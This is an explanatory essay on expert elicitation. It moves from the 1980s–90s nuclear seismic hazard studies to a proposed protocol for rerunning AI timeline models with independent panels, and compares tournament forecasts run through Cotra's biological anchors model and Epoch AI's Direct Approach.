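In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the nuclear regulator to reassess the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard, where one had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. The regulator commissioned a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and recommended that the nuclear industry run an independent one, which the Electric Power Research Institute did. Both studies estimated the yearly probability that shaking at a site exceeds a given level by combining the rate of earthquakes in each area with equations for how shaking fades with distance. Large earthquakes are rare in the region, so many inputs had to come from judgment.

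Livermore used 11 experts on earthquake rates and 5 on ground motion (Sobel, *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*). The industry study covered 56 of the same 69 plants and organised its earthquake experts into six teams. Each team had at least one seismologist, one geologist and one geophysicist, and all the teams shared a database and met at seven two-day workshops (McGuire, 1994, *Using expert opinion for assessing seismic hazard in low-seismicity areas*). The teams still drew very different maps of where earthquakes could start.

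The two studies ranked the plants in roughly the same order, but Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher. At some sites the means were orders of magnitude apart, though the medians were closer. The National Research Council explained in a 1997 review that when estimates span several powers of ten, the largest ones dominate the mean. Livermore had traced the gap to three modelling choices, including different equations for ground motion, but the council pointed out that this didn't explain why competent people with similar data had chosen such different inputs.

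A large part of the explanation turned out to be the wording of the questions. The number of earthquakes N expected at magnitude m follows

log N = a − b·m

and Livermore had sent its experts questionnaires asking for a, b and the uncertainty in each. The two numbers are correlated. Someone who knows how often small earthquakes happen can believe in a high a only together with a high b. If a simulation draws them separately, a high a can meet a low b, and the result is far more large earthquakes than the expert believes in.

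In 1992 Livermore interviewed the experts again and asked how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but the uncertainty shrank a great deal. The new answers and new estimates of ground motion together cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. The new earthquake rates alone accounted for a factor of about 5. The remaining gap between the two studies was small enough that the National Research Council called their agreement satisfactory.

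So the same experts, with much the same central beliefs, produced a very different headline number when the questions changed. But before the second round of interviews, Livermore gave each expert curves calculated from the 1980s answers, so the stability of their preferred values is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same values without seeing the curves.

The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry institute then sponsored a committee to write guidelines. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that differences between such studies come mostly from procedure rather than earth science, although it noted that nobody had fully explained this particular gap. It criticised earlier studies for giving experts too little time to discuss the evidence and too little feedback on what their answers implied.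 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since updated the guidelines, drawing on more than 20 years of experience. The current version requires defined roles, an evaluation of all relevant data, an explicit account of uncertainty, documentation detailed enough to reproduce the result, and peer reviewers who follow the project from the start.

The guidelines by Budnitz and colleagues aim to represent a scientific community's beliefs as accurately as possible, and therefore recommend showing experts the calculated hazard before they finalise their answers. In a test of whether a forecast comes from the model or its inputs, that feedback would let experts adjust their inputs until they liked the forecast date, so they can see that date only after their answers are final.

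### Degrees of independence

An organiser can exclude from the panel anyone who helped build the model or supplied values for it, but the remaining members may still remember a famous forecast. The practical solution is to ask them at the end which models they know and what values they remember, then report the results separately for those who remember none.

Panelists will inevitably share some sources, and preventing this wouldn't be desirable. Everyone who estimates the growth of training compute will use much the same public records, and a rerun is supposed to detect agreement that comes from those records. Sharing a source is a problem only when the source is itself a judgment, such as Cotra's estimate of the required compute.

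Budnitz and colleagues call complete independence between experts "virtually impossible" and aim for equal interdependence, in which every expert has seen all the models and data. Someone rerunning a timeline model can show every expert the same data but keep the models hidden.

Social circles are the most difficult to deal with. Many people who think about AI timelines read the same forums and know each other, and their errors are likely to be correlated. If the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, a panel of n people carries as much information as

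n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty people are worth three, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. Recruiting more people from the same circle therefore achieves very little. Chip engineers, economists who study research productivity, and forecasters with good records in other fields would add more, even if each of them knows less about AI.

### From parameters to questions

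The first step is to list every parameter and rank them by how far each one moves the forecast date. The ranking should use wide ranges, because an original range that is too narrow can make an important parameter look minor. Most people won't answer more than about a dozen questions carefully, so the panel estimates only the top-ranked parameters and the rest keep their original values.

Each parameter then becomes a question about something people could in principle observe, with a unit, a date and a rule for settling the answer. For example, forecasters could estimate the longest 80% time horizon, in hours, that METR will have reported by 31 December 2027, with a rule for what happens if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing. "How fast will time horizons grow?" is too vague. If a question doesn't match the model's input, researchers have to convert the answers using their own assumptions,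 as they did when they ran forecasts from a 2022 tournament through Cotra's model.

Asking forecasters about observable quantities can also cause double counting. A forecast of the time horizon in 2030 includes whatever speed-up the forecaster expects from AI helping with AI research. If the model then adds that speed-up, it is counted twice. To avoid this, the organiser can ask for one forecast of what will happen and another of what would happen if AI gave researchers no more help than it does today. The model uses the second forecast, and the organiser can score the first in 2030.

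Some parameters will never have a public measurement. For these, the question can describe an experiment a company could run, such as doubling its research staff while keeping its computers the same. People who have managed research have some relevant experience, but very few have any intuition about an exponent.

### What the panel sees

The questionnaire should leave out the original model's parameter values, because seeing a number can substantially shift people's estimates toward it. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the proportion of African countries in the United Nations, while those who saw 65 gave 45%. A 1987 experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found a similar effect in professionals. Estate agents inspected a house after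 reading its listing price, and their valuations moved by about 41% of the difference between the lowest and highest prices shown.

In the earlier example, the authors expect growth of 1.0 OOM a year and the panel expects 0.4. If the panel's estimate were pulled 40% of the way toward the authors' value, it would rise to 0.64, and the panel's forecast under constant growth would fall from 20 years to 12.5. More than half of the 12-year disagreement would disappear without any new evidence.

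The questionnaire should also leave out the model's name, its equations and any chart of its results, because a panel member who saw any one of these could quickly look up the others. Builders who try not to look at the output while setting their own parameters have a similar aim, but they already know roughly what the model does.

Everyone on the panel gets the same evidence file, with a fixed cut-off date. It contains measurements such as past training costs, chip prices and benchmark results, and leaves out forecasts. EPRI notes that in the earthquake guidelines, an "informed" expert is one with full access to the project's database. Without a common file, differences in knowledge can look like differences in judgment. Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that some tournament forecasters relied on old data and predicted future computing prices higher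 than those already available. Someone other than the model's authors should compile the file, and panel members should be able to suggest additions, which then go to everyone.

### Ranges and dependence

For each question, panel members give at least a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. It helps to ask for the low and high values first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

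The organiser also has to ask how the parameters depend on each other. A forecaster might think, for example, that if time horizons grow very fast, it will be because AI systems are getting good at the kind of task METR uses, in which case full automation of coding would require a longer horizon. One way to capture this is to ask: "If growth turns out to be above your median, how likely is it that the requirement is also above your median?" An answer of 50% means no dependence. If both quantities follow bell curves on a log scale, an answer of c implies a correlation of

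r = sin(π(c − 0.5))

so 70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.59.

Correlation between parameters can substantially change the range of forecast dates. Suppose the median wait is 8 years and the requirement and growth rate each have a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logs. If the two parameters are independent, the 90% interval runs from about 3 to 20 years. With a correlation of 0.59, the median stays the same but the interval narrows to between 4 and 14 or 15 years, because a high requirement usually comes with fast growth.

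### Date priors and the freeze

Each panel member also gives a probability distribution for when the milestone, exactly as the model defines it, will be reached. This date prior is not used in the simulation. Panel members may choose parameters to match a date they have just given, or calculate a date from parameters they have just given. The organiser can randomly assign half the panel to give dates two weeks before the parameters and the other half two weeks after. If the simulated dates match the stated dates much more closely in the first group than in the second, giving a date first probably influenced the parameters.

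Before their answers become final, panel members should see what those answers imply for intermediate quantities, such as the size of the largest training run in 2030. This lets them catch misplaced zeros and misread questions without seeing an arrival date.

The organiser then freezes the answers, the rule for combining them, the treatment of missing answers and the version of the code by depositing copies with an outside party. Testing the code on made-up numbers beforehand can find bugs, but the model runs on the real answers only after the freeze. Panel members can later see the forecast dates and revise their inputs, which provides the feedback that Budnitz and colleagues recommend, but the revised forecasts need to be reported separately.

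### Established protocols

Several protocols for expert elicitation cover parts of this procedure. In Delphi, which dates from the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of senior or forceful experts, but seeing the summary can still move everyone's answers toward the middle of the group's range.

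The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), and they intend its templates and software to be usable even by an untrained facilitator. According to Healthcare Economist's summary, experts first make their judgments privately, then review them together and agree on a consensus distribution. O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts who don't naturally defer to others. The discussion can expose misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss, but a single agreed distribution hides how much the experts differed.

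IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give private estimates, discuss the anonymised results, and then make second private estimates, which the organiser combines mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach consensus. This suits a rerun because the first round provides independent estimates, and comparing it with the second shows whether discussion changes the answer.

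Roger Cooke's classical model also tests the experts, using calibration questions from their own field whose true values the organiser knows or will soon know. Each expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert's record would differ from those percentages at least as much as this expert's does. With ten questions, an expert who has one true value below the 5th percentile, one above the 95th and four in each middle range scores about 0.83. With three below, three above and two in each middle range, the score is about 0.002. Cooke's method multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrower ranges, and gives more weight to experts with a higher combined score.

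Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* reviews 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, but performance-weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median predicted true values 29% better than averaging the experts' medians. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 43%.

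The gain for AI timelines could be smaller. Calibration questions have to resolve soon, so they would cover topics such as next quarter's chip prices or benchmark scores. Someone can forecast those well and have no particular insight into how much capability is needed to automate AI research. A rerun should therefore use equal weights for its main result and report the performance-weighted result next to it.

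### Combining the answers

The simplest way to use a panel is to take the median answer for each parameter and run the model once. This can produce a date that hardly anyone on the panel would accept. Take three people and the constant-growth model:

| | OOMs needed | OOMs gained a year | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 12 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Second person | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
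| Third person | 5 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Median of each input | 8 | 1.0 | 8 |

Running the model on the median inputs gives 8 years, but the median of the three people's own forecasts is 12. The 8-year forecast combines the second person's requirement with the first person's growth rate, and both of those people expect a much longer wait.

If people give full distributions, the organiser runs the model on each person's parameters, including their correlations, and then mixes equal numbers of simulated futures from everyone. Averaging percentiles across people can give a different forecast. Suppose one person's 90% interval for the wait is 4 to 6 years and another's is 16 to 25 years. Averaging the ends gives an interval of 10 to 15.5 years and less than a 5% chance of arrival within 6 years. Mixing the two distributions puts that chance at almost 50%, as it should if the two people are weighted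 equally. Cooke and colleagues also warn against combining percentiles, which they found does more damage under equal weights than under performance weights.

Running the model on each expert's full set of estimates is harder when no one person can answer every question. In the 1980s, Livermore paired each of its 11 earthquake experts with each of its 5 ground-motion experts and ran the model on all 55 pairs. In the later study, it first merged the ground-motion answers into one distribution, and Sobel reports that both methods produced the same hazard. An AI panel with separate specialists for chips and algorithms could use the same pairing, but the pairing would lose any dependence between the two subjects.

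Equal weights also give an extreme answer more influence than it may deserve. Budnitz and colleagues mention an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity could occur throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, that expert would get a fifth of the weight, even if only one seismologist in a hundred agreed. In a timeline forecast, one such person has fairly little effect on the pooled median but can change the tails a lot. If one of five people is sure that the milestone will arrive next year, the pooled chance is at least 20%. Publishing each person's result lets readers see where a number like that comes from, and the organiser doesn't have to decide who is unreasonable.

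### Recent panels as a source of inputs

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already collects some usable forecasts. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its questions have dates and resolution rules, and none asks respondents to supply parameters for a particular timeline model.

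The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late 2025 forecasts of the power capacity of the world's largest data centres. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, while superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. These forecasts are useful for estimating a model's compute growth, but they cover only one component of it. The expert median implies an increase of 0.4 OOMs over six years. The rest of the growth in training compute would have to come from more efficient chips and from developers giving a larger share of capacity to a single training run, and the published highlights give no forecasts for either.

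The same survey asked about scores on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Questions like this are good for calibration because they resolve quickly and distinguish more accurate forecasters from less accurate ones.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which the AI Futures Model could use more directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave it an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected it to reach 8 hours by 2028, and the public expected this by 2037.

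The experts' two answers imply very different growth rates. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 to 8 hours between the end of 2026 and 2030 means doubling about every three years. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach 8 hours in late 2027. Some experts may expect a sharp slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. The wording could also explain the difference, since one question asked for a number of hours and the other for a year. Anyone who took a growth rate from this survey would have to choose between the two rates, and that choice could move a model's forecast date by many years.

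The survey also shows why a cut-off date is needed. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so late respondents could have known that the forecast for December had already almost come true.

LEAP's separate question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can serve as a date prior. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a median year of 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. For someone with exactly these answers, the overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution (0.5 / 0.8), or around 2057. The 2057 figure is comparable to a model median that counts futures in which the milestone never arrives.

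Neither survey's published results cover the capability a milestone requires or the returns to research labour and compute. LEAP can therefore replace some of the inputs that are already based on data, but a rerun that used only its forecasts would not replace the model's most subjective judgments.

### A design for METR's model

METR's model of AI research automation is a good candidate for a full rerun because one person could answer questions about all eight of its parameters in a single interview. The panel could have 24 members: eight machine learning researchers, eight specialists in chips, energy or the economics of research, and eight forecasters with good records. Only about half of the economists in the climate study's growth survey gave complete answers, so the organiser should invite about 50 people.

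If individual estimates of the waiting time vary by a factor of two, a panel of 24 people determines the typical answer to within a factor of about 1.3. METR's median of 2032 is about six years after its publication, so a panel answer of nine years would clearly differ from it but seven would not.

The questions below cover the main quantities in METR's equation without mentioning it.

| Quantity | Question | Conversion |
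|---|---|---|
| Effect of research labour (α) | If an AI company doubled its research staff and kept its compute the same, by what factor would software progress speed up? | log₂ of the answer |
| Effect of compute (ζ) | If it doubled its compute and kept the same staff, by what factor would software progress speed up? | log₂ of the answer |
| Rising difficulty (β) | If staff and compute stayed fixed while software became ten times as efficient, by what factor would its yearly percentage gain fall? | log₁₀ of the answer |
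| Growth of labour and compute (L and C) | How many research staff and how much computing power will the leading AI company have on 31 December 2028? | Yearly growth from today's values |
| Share of research tasks that AI can do (f) | What is the share today, and what would it be with 100 times today's effective compute? | Position and slope of the logistic curve |

Few people could say what the automation curve's midpoint and slope are, so the panel should give two points on the curve instead, which follows Livermore's second method. If someone answers 20% today and 60% with 100 times the effective compute, the curve reaches METR's milestone of 99% after 6.7 OOMs from today. If the second answer is 80%, it takes 4.3 OOMs. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to the second answer, which people can only guess at. As a check, the panel should also say directly how much effective compute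 99% automation would require. Someone whose answer is far from the curve disagrees with the shape that METR assumed, and no choice of parameters would represent that person's view properly.

For a partial rerun of the much larger AI Futures Model, the same panel could answer questions about the ten or so parameters that most affect the forecast date, including the time horizon needed to automate coding.

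The main output is the pooled median date for 99% automation, with an interval calculated by resampling the people on the panel. The write-up should also give the chance of 99% automation by 2030 and by 2040, the share of futures in which it never arrives, and each person's model median next to their date prior. Running the model with every combination of the panel's and METR's values would show which parameters account for any difference between the two forecasts. If more people are available, a second group could answer the same questions after seeing METR's values, and the difference between the two groups would measure how strongly published numbers influence such estimates.

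## Tournament forecasts run through two earlier models

The closest existing work to this kind of study is from 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reran two timeline models, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach. FRI derived inputs from some of the forecasts in a 2022 tournament. With superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090 in Cotra's model and from 2036 to 2065 in Epoch AI's.

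Cotra (2020) invited this kind of check in *Draft report on AI timelines* by linking the model to the forecasting platform Elicit, so that readers could see other people's forecasts for the model's parameters. Cotra explained that most of the work so far had gone into the structure and that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

### A compute requirement based on the brain

The biological anchors model forecasts when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Epoch AI's summary divides the forecast into two parts: a probability distribution over the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and a projection of how much compute developers will be able to afford.

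Nobody can measure the requirement, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. The answer depends on what counts as producing a brain, so the model combines six estimates, called anchors.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
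| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like computing power, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computing power, as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

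(Accounts of the report disagree about whether the short or the long horizon gets the larger weight.)

The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on direct counts of computation. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much per second as a nematode worm. For a human lifetime, the raw count was about 10^27 operations. Cotra set the median ten times higher than that, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

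The neural network anchors assume the AI needs about as much computing power as a brain and has the same general design as today's networks. They differ in the horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra measured this in the time a person would need to take in the same data. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon multiplies the median requirement by about 300. Cotra considered the horizon the model's largest source of uncertainty.

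The anchors' weights add up to 90%. The other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The middle of the combined distribution falls within the medium-horizon anchor.

The second part of the model has three trends. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years until compute is about a million times cheaper. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025, grows quickly, and can't exceed 1% of the output of the largest national economy. Better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that varies by anchor. The model doesn't put distributions on these trends, so all of the spread in its dates comes from the requirement.

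For each year, the model calculates the probability that developers can afford the required compute. This probability is 8% for 2030, 46% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### A requirement based on predicting text

The Direct Approach has the same two parts, but its requirement comes from a scaling law. This is an equation, fitted to existing language models, that relates their error in predicting text to their size and training data. Epoch AI used this one:

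L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is never fully predictable. A and B are constants, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28.

Epoch AI linked prediction error to transformative AI by imagining a judge who tries to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. If L equalled E, no judge could tell the difference. Otherwise, the excess error, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives the judge, so the amount of text an ideal judge needs is inversely proportional to L − E. A human judge needs more text than an ideal one, and the multiplier, called the slowdown factor, has a median of 53.

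Epoch AI assumed that an AI would be transformative if a human judge needed somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens to tell its text from a human's, a range based on the length of a scientific paper. Dividing that number of tokens by the slowdown factor gives the number an ideal judge would need. The ideal judge's number determines the excess error, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that error.

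Modest changes in the judged inputs have large effects on the compute requirement. If a developer divides compute between N and D as efficiently as possible, the excess error falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or roughly C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. An AI that has to pass as human over ten times as much text therefore needs 6.5 OOMs more compute. The 15th and 85th percentiles of the slowdown factor, about 10 and 290, give requirements almost 10 OOMs apart. Epoch AI treats the method as an upper bound, so it shrinks the distribution toward 10^25 operations by a factor of 5/7, which narrows the gap to about 7 OOMs. The requirement still depends mostly on judgment, even though the scaling law removed the need to guess how evolution computes.

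### Who the forecasters were

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and each team wrote up its reasoning. Questions about the distant future used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

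The forecasters didn't have Cotra's or Epoch AI's equations in mind when they made their forecasts, and Epoch AI's model, the Direct Approach, didn't exist yet. But the forecasts weren't fully independent of the earlier work. Hadshar (2023) notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that some teams cited Cotra's report when they discussed AI timelines. Anyone who converts the forecasts into inputs can also see the models' original values while deciding how to do it.

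Discussion made the superforecasters' estimates less independent of each other. On two questions about the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation of their estimates fell by about 40% during the tournament. They did not move closer to the experts in the same way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument did little to change either group's view of the long-term risks.

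The biological anchors rerun focuses on the superforecasters, while the Direct Approach rerun reports superforecasters and experts side by side. Few AI specialists answered the relevant questions, so the expert figures in both reruns combine forecasts from all the experts, including those outside AI. Neither group is clearly the better source of forecasts, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found them about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved.

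### Turning answers into Cotra's inputs

Three tournament questions covered quantities similar to those in Cotra's trends: the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed, the cost of compute in the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training an image classifier. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. For price and spending, Hadshar took the median answers for 2024 and 2050, calculated the constant rate of change between them, and applied it up to 2100. The image classifier question covered only 2024 and 2030.

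| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar at the start | 4 × 10^17 in the 2020 model, 3.8 × 10^18 in a 2022 update | 7 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
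| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

Cotra's starting values are for 2025 and the tournament's are for 2024. The rerun kept Cotra's values for the requirement distribution, the spending cap and the limit on price improvements.

The rerun applied the superforecasters' average growth rate for spending to every year, which discards some of what they forecast. If spending starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only $57 million in 2030. According to a correction in the comments on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* (2023), the superforecasters' median forecast for the largest training run of 2030 was $100 million. They apparently expected spending to double about every four years until 2030 and then far more slowly.

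Some of the differences in the table come from how the questions were defined. Tournament participants forecast a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra's 2022 update assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. This explains much of the fivefold gap between 3.8 × 10^18 and 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. The model's original value for operations per dollar was lower than the superforecasters', so the starting price can't explain why their date is later than 2050.

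The price trends also measure different things. Cotra included gains specific to machine learning, such as lower numerical precision and memory placed closer to the processor, which the tournament question left out. Cotra and the tournament forecasters did disagree about the long run, because Cotra put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing. Cotra also considered the hardware forecast the most likely to be mistaken and trusted it less after 2040.

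Cotra's spending estimate included training runs that companies never release, which she guessed cost two to eight times as much as published ones. The tournament's rules also covered unreleased runs, but the participants' written reasoning doesn't mention them. Multiplying $35 million by eight gives $280 million, still well below $1 billion.

To forecast spending growth, Cotra started from what a company might eventually pay for a transformative system, arrived at $100 billion for a training run in 2040, and worked backwards. Many tournament participants instead started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. One of their arguments for low forecasts was that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years.

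The algorithm forecasts are the hardest to compare. The tournament asked how efficiently a new system could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Cotra started from similar data but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly. Hadshar tested the effect of this assumption by multiplying the superforecasters' halving time by 1.7, from 1.6 to 2.7 years. The results barely changed, probably because algorithmic progress reaches the model's limits well before 2100 at either rate.

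### Results in biological anchors

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Another FRI post gives the superforecasters' median as about 2080, but their probabilities fit 2090 better. They reach 35% in 2070 and 60% in 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088.

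Growth in spending had the largest effect, followed by the price of compute. The superforecasters' rates give a largest training run of about $300 million by 2050. Cotra's rates would give about $1 trillion, or roughly $500 billion with spending capped at 1% of the largest economy, which is still more than a thousand times as much. The superforecasters also expected compute prices to fall more slowly, which reduces the compute in the largest run by another factor of seven. Their faster algorithmic progress offsets some of this difference until it reaches its limits.

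The range from 2065 to after 2100 reflects the superforecasters' uncertainty about the trends, but it isn't a standard 90% interval. The most aggressive run combines the group's 5th percentile for chip prices with its 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms. If the three trends were independent, the chance of all of them being that extreme would be about 1 in 8,000. The range therefore overstates the uncertainty from the trends unless they tend to move together. It also leaves out any disagreement about the requirement.

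The experts' central forecasts gave similar results. Their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance by 2050 and were the only set of tournament inputs that produced a higher probability than Cotra's.

### Results in the Direct Approach

In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's model. The tournament's chip-price question didn't correspond to any of that model's inputs, so Hadshar replaced only the inputs for algorithmic progress and spending.

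| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
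| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth again mattered most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost had very little effect. The median of 2036 comes from the August 2023 version of the model. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its own estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress, which is largely why the default median is now 2029.

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra's inputs assume, but slower progress than Epoch AI's. Their median, a halving every 1.6 years, is 0.19 OOMs a year, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 for Cotra and 0.21 to 0.65 for Epoch AI. The second rerun may also have understated the progress they expected, because Epoch AI's model turns a range for algorithmic progress into a bell curve around its midpoint. The midpoint of the range used, 0.09 to 0.20, is about 0.15, which is almost a quarter slower than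 the superforecasters' median.

The Direct Approach post contradicts itself in two places. Its caveats give the chance of transformative AI by 2070 as 35% for superforecasters and 46% for experts, while its summary tables give 53% and 65%. This section uses the summary figures, which are more plausible because a median of 2065 requires a chance of at least 50% by 2070. The post also gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as both 0.21 to 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.75. Epoch AI had replaced the higher range on 31 July 2023, three weeks before the post appeared.

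The software also had two problems. Repeated runs gave different answers, so Hadshar averaged five for each figure and discarded three results, out of about 50, that fell after 2100. Three days after the post, Epoch AI fixed the bug in its training requirements. Neither problem is likely to account for a shift of 29 years.

### Comparing models and inputs

The medians from the two reruns fit into a two-by-two table like the one for the invented example.

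| | Authors' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Effect of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2050 | about 2090 | about 40 years later |
| Direct Approach | 2036 | 2065 | 29 years later |
| Effect of the model | 14 years earlier | about 25 years earlier | |

The superforecasters' inputs add about 35 years to the forecast, averaged over the two models. Switching from biological anchors to the Direct Approach removes about 20 years, averaged over the two sets of inputs. The two effects interact, since the superforecasters' inputs add 11 more years in biological anchors than in the Direct Approach.

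The inputs also matter more than the model when their effects are measured as ratios. Counting from 2023, changing the inputs multiplies the wait by 2.5 in biological anchors and by 3.2 in the Direct Approach, while changing the model multiplies or divides it by 1.6 to 2.1. On this measure, though, the Direct Approach appears more sensitive to the inputs than biological anchors, reversing the earlier order.

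Probabilities are a useful check on the medians, which depend on curves that rise slowly late in the century. With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability in the biological anchors model rises by less than one percentage point a year after 2070, so a five-point difference would move the median by about six years.

| | Biological anchors, Cotra's inputs | Biological anchors, superforecasters' inputs | Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs |
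|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 70% | 38% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 80% | 66% |

For 2050, changing the inputs lowers the chance of transformative AI by 26 to 32 percentage points, and changing the model raises it by 18 to 24. For 2100, changing the inputs makes a difference of 14 to 18 points, and changing the model only 2 to 6. The forecast for this century therefore depends far more on who supplied the trends than on which model was used.

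This comparison is only approximate, mainly because nobody asked the superforecasters how much compute transformative AI would need. Each model therefore kept its authors' compute requirement in both columns. As a result, the "effect of the model" includes the difference between Cotra's judgments about the brain and Epoch AI's judgments about text, both of which are inputs by most definitions. If the superforecasters had supplied a requirement, the effect of the inputs could have been much larger or much smaller.

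The authors' column also mixes two sets of trends. Epoch AI used newer data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress, so part of the 14-year difference between 2050 and 2036 comes from inputs. The superforecasters' column isn't uniform either, because the Direct Approach kept Epoch AI's hardware projections. A cleaner test would run Epoch AI's trends through Cotra's model and Cotra's trends through Epoch AI's model.

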